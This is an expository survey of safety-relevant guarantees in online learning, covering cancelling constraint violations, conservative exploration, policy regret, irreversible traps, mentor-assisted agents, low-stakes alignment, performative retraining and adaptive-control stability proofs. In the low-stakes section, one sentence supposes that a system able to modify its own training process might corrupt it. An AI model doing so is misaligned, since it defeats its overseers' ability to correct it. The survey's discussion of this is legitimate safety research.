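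For arbitrary data, a guarantee can require correct averages over smaller groups of rounds. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires correct coverage separately among rounds with similar thresholds. The forecaster that alternates between full and empty sets fails this test because it has 100% coverage in one group and 0% in the other. However, the coverage error in a group of $n$ rounds can shrink no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the constant-step bound on overall coverage error shrinks like $1/T$. Requiring short intervals also weakens the coverage guarantee. Srinivas (2025) proves in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that, on arbitrary sequences, an algorithm must miss more often than the target rate if it keeps its average interval length within a fixed factor of the best fixed interval's length. The ratio of its miss rate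 to the target rate depends on the length allowed.

### Safety violations that cancel out

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent plays one episode after another and tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost, such as damage or energy use, below a limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over $K$ episodes. If $C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$ and $c$ is the limit, the two totals are

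$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[C(\pi_k)-c\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\,C(\pi_k)-c\}.$$

The first allows what Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent alternates between policies that cost 15 and 5. After 1,000 episodes, the first total is zero and the second is 2,500. Regret on the reward can cancel too, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best policy that respects it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an agent can therefore have zero regret on both the reward and the constraint while being unsafe in every other episode. Driving a vehicle too carefully in one episode does not undo the damage from hitting a wall in the previous one.

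Common algorithms are prone to this behaviour. A primal-dual algorithm puts a price $\lambda$ on the cost and looks for a policy with a high reward after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost. The price rises after a violation and falls after an episode with room to spare:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-c)\}.$$

If the price starts at zero, adding up these updates shows that the first total is at most $\lambda_{K+1}/\eta$. A bounded price therefore guarantees a small average violation, much as a bounded threshold guaranteed long-run coverage. But the policy can still swing between too risky and too cautious as the price moves, and Müller and colleagues observed this in simulations.

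Later papers call the second total "strong violation" and define "strong regret" for the reward in the same way. If strong violation over 10,000 episodes is at most 100, no more than 100 episodes can exceed the limit by 1 or more. The main results are below, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Strong regret | Strong violation | Drawback or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | Solves a large linear program in every episode |
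| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | Slow rate |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | No proof that the latest policy converges |
| Zuo and colleagues | $K^{5/6}$ | Nearly constant | Loses more reward |
| Kitamura and colleagues | $\sqrt K$ | None | Needs a known safe policy |

Müller and colleagues damped the swings by adding terms to the objective that discourage extreme policies and large Lagrange multipliers. Their primal-dual algorithm was the first with a sublinear bound on both strong totals, but the bound is of order $K^{0.93}$, which for 10,000 episodes is over 5,000, compared with 100 for $\sqrt K$. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, replaced the gradually moving multiplier with one that is either zero or very high, depending on whether the current policy appears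 to break the limit. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) builds up the multiplier only from estimated violations, so cautious episodes do not lower it, and also bounds strong violation at order $\sqrt K$.

Another approach is to aim below the limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. Early caution reduces reward, which is why the algorithm's strong regret grows like $K^{5/6}$.

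To rule out violations altogether, the agent needs to know a safe policy from the start. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with a policy that respects the limit by a margin $\xi$. It uses this policy while it is still unsure, and afterwards chooses only policies that are safe even under a pessimistic estimate of the constraint. With high probability, no episode's policy breaks the limit. But the main term of the regret bound is proportional to $1/\xi$, so halving the margin doubles that term, and we don't yet know whether a better algorithm could avoid this. All these results concern expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit by chance.

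### Saving up for bad rounds

A company with a working method may want a learner to try alternatives without falling far behind that method. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) formalizes this as a bandit problem in which the learner's total reward must, at every point in the run, be at least a fixed share of what the existing method would have earned by then. The learner can risk any surplus over this minimum on trying alternatives.

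Suppose the default earns 10 per round and the learner's total must stay at or above 90% of what the default would have earned. The learner's budget is the amount by which its total exceeds that minimum. Each default round adds 1 to the budget, and each worthless round, which earns nothing, subtracts 9. After 100 default rounds, the learner can take 11 worthless rounds in a row, because it has earned 1,000 and the minimum after 111 rounds is 999. An option that earns 12 adds 3 per round, so 1,000 rounds of it allow 333 worthless rounds in a row. The better the learner has done so far, the longer the bad stretch the constraint allows. The learner can also repeat nine default rounds and one worthless round forever without violating the constraint.

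The constraint must hold at every round, but it applies to the running total. Enforcing it throughout the run rather than only at the end barely changes the regret one can guarantee, since the lower bound in *Conservative Bandits* already applies when only the final total counts. Efroni and colleagues still consider algorithms that meet this constraint too cautious to perform well in practice, because they must build up a budget before exploring.

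Stage-wise constraints remove the budget. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least a fixed share of the baseline's reward in that round. In the example, every round must be worth at least 9, whatever the learner has earned before. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) makes the corresponding demand for every episode. (A later section covers tests of a new policy before it replaces the old one.)

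A per-step guarantee slows learning, because the learner cannot just try an option that might be worthless. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), the set of actions is convex and reward is linear in the action, so a learner can blend a new option with the default. If the new option might be worth as little as 0, a blend with 10% of it is worth at least 9, so it is safe. But the blend also shrinks the new option's effect on the reward to a tenth, while the noise stays the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, estimating the new option's value with a standard error of 1 takes 100 rounds of the new option alone but 10,000 rounds of the blend. The learner can reduce the number of rounds by raising the new option's share once the evidence shows that it isn't worthless. Where options cannot be blended, the learner may never be able to try the new one.

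### Ten mistakes, but when?

In the mistake-bound model, a learner labels items one at a time in whatever order an opponent chooses, and some rule from a known set labels all of them correctly. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes. Suppose there are 1,024 rules and the learner goes with the majority of those that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long the run. But the opponent can delay the tenth mistake by first presenting a million items on which the remaining rules agree.

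The learner could anticipate such a mistake because the remaining rules would give different answers for the item. "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning uses these differences. At each step the learner must either answer correctly or abstain, and after abstaining it sees the right answer. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) describes KWIK as requiring numerical predictions to be within a set tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. This guarantee applies to every step, and the total that now needs a bound is the number of abstentions.

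A KWIK learner may have to abstain many times. Suppose that at most one of 1,023 mushroom species is poisonous. A learner that calls every species safe until it is proved wrong makes at most one mistake, but that mistake is calling the poisonous species safe. A KWIK learner has to abstain on every species it has not seen, up to 1,023 times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty and an abstention carries a finite one. Relaxed versions allow a fixed number of wrong answers, and allowing one here would make all the abstentions unnecessary. KWIK also depends on one of the rules being right. If none is, the remaining rules may agree on a wrong answer.

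In reinforcement learning, a PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") limits the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ in advance, so an agent with a threshold of 0.1 may stay 0.09 short forever. Uniform-PAC bounds, which Dann and colleagues introduced, cover every threshold at once. If $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of episodes with a gap above $\varepsilon$, then

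$$\Pr\big[\,N(\varepsilon)\le F(\varepsilon)\ \text{for all }\varepsilon>0\,\big]\ge1-\delta,$$

where the limit $F(\varepsilon)$ grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$.

For example, let $F(\varepsilon)=100/\varepsilon^2$. Then at most 400 episodes can have a gap above 0.5, and at most 10,000 can have a gap above 0.1. The $k$-th largest gap is therefore at most $10/\sqrt k$, and summing over $T$ episodes bounds the regret by $20\sqrt T$. A Uniform-PAC bound thus implies both a regret bound and convergence. The converse is false, because the system that collapses on the perfect squares has a regret bound but no Uniform-PAC bound.

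Uniform-PAC still doesn't limit when bad episodes occur. The 400th episode with a gap above 0.5 could come after a million good ones, which the bound on every round that Liu and colleagues require would rule out. According to Dann and colleagues, the stronger guarantee takes little extra computation. Their algorithm uses confidence intervals that remain valid however long the run lasts. The main limitations are that the algorithm represents each state separately, which is impractical for large problems, and that the definition applies only to tasks that start afresh in every episode, whereas in a single unbroken run one bad action can affect everything that follows.

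## When an update changes what the system can do later

Ordinary regret evaluates the comparator on the losses that the system faced, even if the comparator's choices would have led to different ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, liken the comparator to a player who secretly plays a different sequence while the opponent goes on reacting to the original one. They define policy regret to avoid this. If $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the loss in round $t$ after the actions $x_1$ to $x_t$, the two notions are

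$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y),$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

They are equal if each loss depends only on the latest action. For an example where they differ, suppose a factory can run a machine hard or gently each hour, and running it hard makes it overheat the next hour. The losses are as follows.

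| | Run hard now | Run gently now |
|---|---|---|
| Ran gently last hour | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ran hard last hour | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Running the machine hard gives a loss 0.1 lower in the current hour than running it gently, whatever happened in the previous hour. A learner that always runs it hard therefore has no ordinary regret. But over 10,000 hours its total loss is about 8,000, while always running the machine gently would have given a total loss of 2,000, so its policy regret is about 6,000.

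In this example, ordinary regret is 0.1 times the number of gentle hours and policy regret is about 0.6 times the number of hard ones, so no learner can keep both sublinear. An algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret must run the machine hard nearly all the time. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts to the learner.

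If the effect of an action wears off within $m$ rounds, there is a simple repair. Arora and colleagues make the learner repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau>m$, and give it only the average loss of the batch. With batches of ten hours, running gently costs between 0.20 and 0.27 per hour and running hard between 0.73 and 0.80, so the learner's feedback now includes most of the damage from overheating. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

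$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, this bound is about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds with two actions, $m=1$ and batches of ten, compared with about 310 for ordinary regret. In general, batching raises the bound's growth rate from $\sqrt T$ to $T^{2/3}$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that opponents react only to the learner's last $m$ policies, so after repeating a policy $m$ times, the learner sees how they would respond to it in the long run.

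No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses an opponent that looks only at the learner's first action. With two actions, the learner must choose at least one of them in round 1 with probability at least one half. The opponent sets every later loss to 1 if the learner chose that action in round 1 and to 0 if it didn't. The learner's later actions don't affect these losses, so its ordinary regret is zero, but its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more.

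### Two doors

The wrong first action in that proof leads into a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. Suppose an agent faces two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent has no information about which is which. If it opens the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ when the left door is the good one and $pT$ when the right door is. One of these is at least $T/2$, so no learner has sublinear regret in both environments. Giving the agent a corridor where it can wait for a reward of 0.5 per round doesn't help, because waiting forever also gives a regret of $T/2$.

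Regret bounds in reinforcement learning usually assume there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. They may assume that the environment restarts after every episode, or that every state remains reachable from every other. Another approach measures each shortfall against what the agent could still achieve from its current state, so opportunities already lost to a trap no longer count against it. Kosoy warns that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

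A system that modifies itself can also create a trap, for example by deleting the procedure that installs further changes. Keeping an archive of old versions makes some of these mistakes reversible. Another approach is to require a proof before each change. Later sections cover both.

### Optimal from inside the trap

Asymptotic optimality measures the shortfall from the agent's current situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced it for a very general class, which contains every deterministic environment that a computer program can generate. Later work allows random environments as well. The value of a policy $\pi$ after the history $h_t$ is its expected discounted future reward,

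$$V^\pi(h_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_kr_k\,\Big|\,h_t\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in round $k$ and $\gamma_k$ its weight. If $V^*$ is the best possible value, strong asymptotic optimality means that $V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to0$ in every environment of the class. The weak form requires this only of the average gap over time. Both forms are lenient about traps, as Lattimore and Hutter note.

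Even so, no deterministic policy can achieve the strong form if a program can compute the discount weights. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, 29 consecutive "down" moves lose about a quarter of the value, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs. Suppose a second environment is identical up to that time, but a later run of 29 "down" moves unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, and its value stays at least 0.25 below the best possible.

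An agent that explores at random can escape this argument. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves strong asymptotic optimality for Inq, an agent with a bounded planning horizon that explores more when it expects to learn more. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also uses asymptotic optimality, and proves that an agent without an explicit model of its environment gets within a chosen tolerance of optimal.

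But that much exploration is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", a way to get almost maximal reward forever.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although the situation where it could do so keeps recurring. Some environment in the class matches everything the agent has seen, but in it one more try leads to maximal reward forever.
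2. The agent would be far from optimal in that environment, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.
3. If one of these courses destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is below 1% after 500 tries.

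The only alternative to destruction is that opportunities for it stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't even destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities. The theorem gives no time scale, so destruction could come arbitrarily late. But the result is more worrying than the failure of regret bounds, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

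An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Under their prior and a discount factor of 0.9, one early try of the second action raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed try in round 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is about 1%, while another failed try would reduce the value by a tenth. The agent therefore stops trying, even though it may be missing out on a better reward.

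Leike and colleagues keep asymptotic optimality and restrict the environment instead. Their recoverability assumption compares two agents in round $t$. One has followed the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the start, and the other has followed an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and switches to the optimal one only now. The difference in value must vanish, even for the worst $\pi$:

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb E^{\pi^*}[V^*(h_t)]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[V^*(h_t)]\Big|\to0.$$

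This assumption restricts the discounting as well as the environment. Suppose an agent can always return to a good state, but only after ten rounds without reward. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, those ten rounds always reduce the value by about 10%, so the assumption fails. With the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the agent's planning horizon grows over time, and the same delay reduces the value by about 5% in round 10,000 and 0.5% in round 1,000,000. If the assumption holds and the horizon grows more slowly than $t$, convergence in expectation implies sublinear regret. If the horizon grew in proportion to $t$, a single period of exploration could take up a fixed share of the whole run.

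### Asking for help

Kosoy allows traps but gives the agent an adviser. In each round, the agent either acts itself or lets the adviser act and watches. In every state, the adviser must never enter a trap and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon>0$. It can otherwise choose poorly. If no action leads to a trap, an adviser that picks actions at random meets both conditions, so an agent that always delegated could still have linear regret.

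The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It samples one according to their current probabilities and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates the choice to the adviser. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which leaves a small risk of dropping the true one. In the two-door example, the agent delegates the first choice, and the adviser opens the good door.

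Kosoy's bounds use a discount factor $\gamma$, so $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the number of rounds. Regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$, except with a probability that vanishes as $H$ grows. Ignoring constants, $H=10{,}000$ gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. The constants are large because the regret bound grows like $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. The theorem covers only finitely many states and actions.

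Two later papers remove the limit on states. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which works in any environment with computable probabilities and defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) get rates for infinitely many states by assuming that knowledge carries over between similar states. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its regret and its number of queries grow sublinearly. Regret compares the agent with the mentor starting from the same state, so it includes the full loss from entering a trap. However, regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ when $n$ numbers describe a state. For 10,000 rounds,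 ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for $n=1$ and about 6,600 for $n=10$.

Each of these results assumes that the adviser, rather than the agent, knows where the traps are. This assumption is reasonable for surgery or driving, where people already know many of the fatal mistakes. It is stronger for changes to a system's own code, whose consequences the adviser may not foresee either. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a human mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise it as dangerous.

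### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether sublinear regret is enough depends on how much harm one decision can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

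In the formal version, $U_t(y)$ is the expected value of the whole future if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and is aligned from then on. The consequences of the output are already part of $U_t$, unlike the losses in ordinary regret. If $y_t$ is the system's output and $y_t^*$ the output of an aligned system, then $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$, since both sides describe a system that becomes aligned after round $t$. The total shortfall is therefore a sum over rounds:

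$$\sum_{t}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Let $\rho$ be the most that one output can change this value, and $k$ the delay in rounds before new data affect the system. Christiano's goal is a total shortfall of order $\rho k\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds worth 1 each, and the delay is ten rounds. If one output can reduce the value by at most 1, the bound is about 1,000, or a tenth of the total. If one output can destroy all the value, $\rho$ is 10,000 and the bound is about 10 million, which is useless because the total is only 10,000.

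Christiano acknowledges two weak points in the argument. Nobody can compute $U_t$, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear, and the $\sqrt T$ bound for gradient descent requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Low stakes also don't make a system safe if nobody can evaluate its decisions, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps. The setting also excludes systems that can corrupt their own training process before the next retraining, and a system that can modify that process might well do so.

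In a high-stakes setting, the total risk over the run has to be small, not just the average, because a single catastrophe in 10,000 rounds is already too many. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore aims for total regret that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The paper shows that, with a mentor and the same assumption about similar states, this is no harder than getting sublinear regret in ordinary online learning.

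### Retraining on the last model's effects

No single decision need be fatal for updates to go wrong. A bank whose model predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study repeated retraining in such cases. If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is its loss on an example $z$, retraining means

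$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the last model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimises the performative risk, $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, where $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying model $\theta$.

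Convergence depends on three constants. Moving the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$ (in earth mover's distance, roughly how far the average data point has to move). The gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data or the parameters. And the loss curves upward in $\theta$ at least as fast as $\tfrac\gamma2\theta^2$. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, the gradients by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, and the retrained models by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$:

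$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, the models converge to a unique stable point, because each retraining shrinks their distance to it by a fixed factor. With a factor of one half, ten retrainings remove more than 99.9% of the initial distance. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one example, the outcome is 0 if $\theta\ge\tfrac12$ and 1 otherwise, and the loss is $(\text{outcome}-\theta)^2$. Retraining makes $\theta$ alternate between 0 and 1 forever, with a loss of 1 each time, while a model that stayed at $\tfrac12$ would have a loss of only $\tfrac14$.

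Even when retraining converges, it may not find the best model. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a forecaster predicts the chance that a coin lands heads, and the forecast influences the coin. If the forecast is $0.5+\theta$, the true chance is $0.7+0.25\theta$. The expected squared error when the forecast is used is $0.25-0.4\theta+0.5\theta^2$. Starting from a forecast of 0.5, retraining gives 0.7, 0.75, 0.7625 and so on towards 0.767, where the forecast equals the true chance. But the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.9. The true chance is then 0.8, so the forecast is wrong by 0.1, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

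A developer who starts with the best forecast and retrains gets the following results.

| Forecast in use | Chance of heads | Loss in use | Loss of the retrained forecast on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.17000 | 0.16000 |
| 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.17500 | 0.17438 |
| 0.775 | 0.769 | 0.17781 | 0.17777 |
| 0.767 (limit) | 0.767 | 0.17889 | 0.17889 |

Every candidate beats the incumbent on current data, so an acceptance rule that used these data would approve every update, even though each one increases the loss in use. At the stable point, the same rule would reject the best forecast, which has a loss of 0.197 on current data but 0.170 once it is in use. More data would not help, because the comparison contains no sampling error.

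The loss can get much worse than this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the data point $z$ is always $\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac\gamma2\theta^2$. With $\beta=\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$, each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, while the loss in use is $-0.25\theta^2$. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, retraining from the best model, $\theta=1$, therefore converges to the worst, $\theta=0$. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal points by $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In this example the distance is 1, the largest distance from 0 that the interval allows, so the bound of 1.5 rules nothing out.

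Low ordinary regret does not rule out this problem. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that if an algorithm has regret $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ on the data its own models produce, a random draw from those models is stable up to an error of $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. This holds however the data depend on the model, even where finding a single stable model is computationally intractable or no such model exists. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, gradient descent with shrinking steps settles around $\tfrac12$. The result holds because low ordinary regret and stability both mean that no fixed model would have done much better on the data as they were. Neither accounts for the different data that another model would have produced.

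Comparing models on the data each would produce is the counterpart of policy regret. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, measure regret by the loss in use, and the last model their algorithm produces is nearly optimal. The algorithm requires the data to respond smoothly, but it doesn't need convexity. Miller and colleagues first estimate how the data respond and then optimise with that estimate. This is easy for the coin if we know the response is linear. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 produce chances of 0.7 and 0.75, which are enough to work out the whole response and the best forecast, 0.9. However, the developer has to deploy models to learn from them, and some of these may be bad. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that iterative methods are only guaranteed to find the optimum if the loss in use is convex.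 Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex for $\varepsilon\le\gamma/(2\beta)$, half the threshold for convergence, under a further condition on how the data respond.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that if part of what a model predicts is independent of the model, suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence is. The paper applies the same idea to language models trained on model-generated data.

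The contraction condition requires a distance between models, which is hard to define for a system that edits its own code. Sengupta uses the condition to limit updates in a self-evolving agent whose language model stays frozen. The agent adjusts a short list of numbers that determine how often it uses each of several written strategies, so the distance between two settings is easy to measure. Changes to the prompts and tools have no natural distance, so Sengupta counts each as one unit and uses the rewards after deployment to estimate its effect on later data.

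## Stability proofs in adaptive control

An adaptive controller steers a system while it is still learning how the system responds. Let $y_t$ be the distance of an output, such as a temperature, from its target. In each round the controller chooses an input $u_t$, and the controlled system (engineers call it the plant) responds according to

$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+u_t,$$

where $a$ is unknown. A controller that knew $a$ would choose $u_t=-a\,y_t$ and reach the target in one round. An adaptive controller puts its current estimate $\hat a_t$ in place of $a$ and updates the estimate after every round. If the estimate is too high by $\tilde a_t$, the next output is $-\tilde a_t\,y_t$.

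Suppose the output starts at 1 and the estimate is too high by 3. Without updates, the output would go 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. With the update rule described below, it goes 1, −3, 4.5, −0.68, 0.005, while the estimation error falls from 3 to 1.5, then 0.15, then 0.007.

Proofs in this field usually show that all signals, including the estimates, stay bounded and that the difference between the plant and a reference model of the desired behaviour goes to zero. According to Gibson and Acharya, the proofs cover arbitrary starting conditions, even those where the plant and the initial controller together are unstable, as in the example. Boundedness is hard to prove here because the estimates influence the outputs, which are the data for the next estimate. Online learning theory usually assumes that the data are bounded.

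### A distance that never grows

Gibson and Acharya present the standard argument for online regression, where a system predicts $y_t=\theta_*\cdot x_t$ from inputs $x_t$ without knowing the true parameters $\theta_*$. Let $\tilde\theta_t$ be the difference between the estimate and $\theta_*$. The prediction error is then $e_t=\tilde\theta_t\cdot x_t$. The system takes a gradient step on the squared error, with a step size that shrinks when the inputs are large:

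$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\tilde\theta_t-\eta_t e_t x_t,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{\alpha}{m+\|x_t\|^2},\qquad 0<\alpha<2,\quad m>0.$$

The Lyapunov function is the squared distance to the true parameters, $V_t=\|\tilde\theta_t\|^2$.

1. Expanding the square after the update gives $V_{t+1}=V_t-2\eta_te_t^2+\eta_t^2e_t^2\|x_t\|^2$.
2. Since $\eta_t\|x_t\|^2$ is less than $\alpha$, the last term is smaller than the middle one, and
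$$V_{t+1}-V_t\le-\alpha(2-\alpha)\,\frac{e_t^2}{m+\|x_t\|^2}\le0.$$
3. Adding up all rounds makes the left side telescope. As $V$ cannot fall below zero,
$$\sum_{t}\frac{e_t^2}{m+\|x_t\|^2}\le\frac{V_1}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}.$$
4. If the inputs are bounded, the squared errors therefore have a finite sum, so the errors go to zero.

The regret proof for gradient descent expands the same squared distance, but the distance can grow in that proof. It can't grow in the stability proof because we assume that one set of parameters predicts perfectly in every round. Because this comparator has no loss, the finite sum in step 4 is also a regret bound, and it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The step size also doesn't need to shrink over time.

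The controller in the opening example uses this rule with $\alpha=m=1$ and $x_t=y_t$. Step 3 applies even though the outputs are not assumed to be bounded. It shows that $y_{t+1}^2/(1+y_t^2)$ has a finite sum and therefore goes to zero, so the output does too.

### Better parameters, worse predictions

Step 2 is a per-step guarantee because it holds for each update separately. But it applies to the parameters, not the output. In the opening example, the squared distance falls from 9 to 2.25 to 0.02 while the output moves from 1 to −3 to 4.5.

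An update can also cause a larger error, for example when two parameters have initial errors of 1 and −1 and the inputs alternate between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, again with $\alpha=m=1$.

| Round | Input | Squared distance before the round | Prediction error | Error without the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
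| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.81 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 | (1, 1) | 0.51 | −0.42 | −0.17 |

In round 2 the two initial mistakes would have cancelled, but the first update corrected only one of them. Every later update also makes the next prediction worse than it would have been without that update. Yet the errors shrink by about a fifth every two rounds, and the squared errors add up to about 3.1, below the bound of 6. A system that never updated would have a squared error of 1 in every odd round, for a total of 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. An acceptance rule that compared candidate and incumbent on the next input would have rejected every update.

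### Long calm periods

The proof doesn't bound the time after which the prediction errors must stay small. Suppose the input is $(1,0)$ for a million rounds. The estimate of the first parameter converges, while the estimate of the second stays wrong by 1. The predictions become nearly exact, but when the input $(0,1)$ arrives, the error is 1.

To make the parameters themselves converge, the inputs must be persistently exciting. Some window length $T$ and some $\beta>0$ must satisfy

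$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}x_\tau x_\tau^{\top}\succeq\beta I\quad\text{for every }t,$$

which means that every window contains a minimum amount of information about every combination of parameters. The inputs in the table satisfy this with $\beta=0.38$ for any two consecutive rounds. Gibson and Acharya note that the condition is necessary and sufficient for exponential convergence of the parameters from any starting point.

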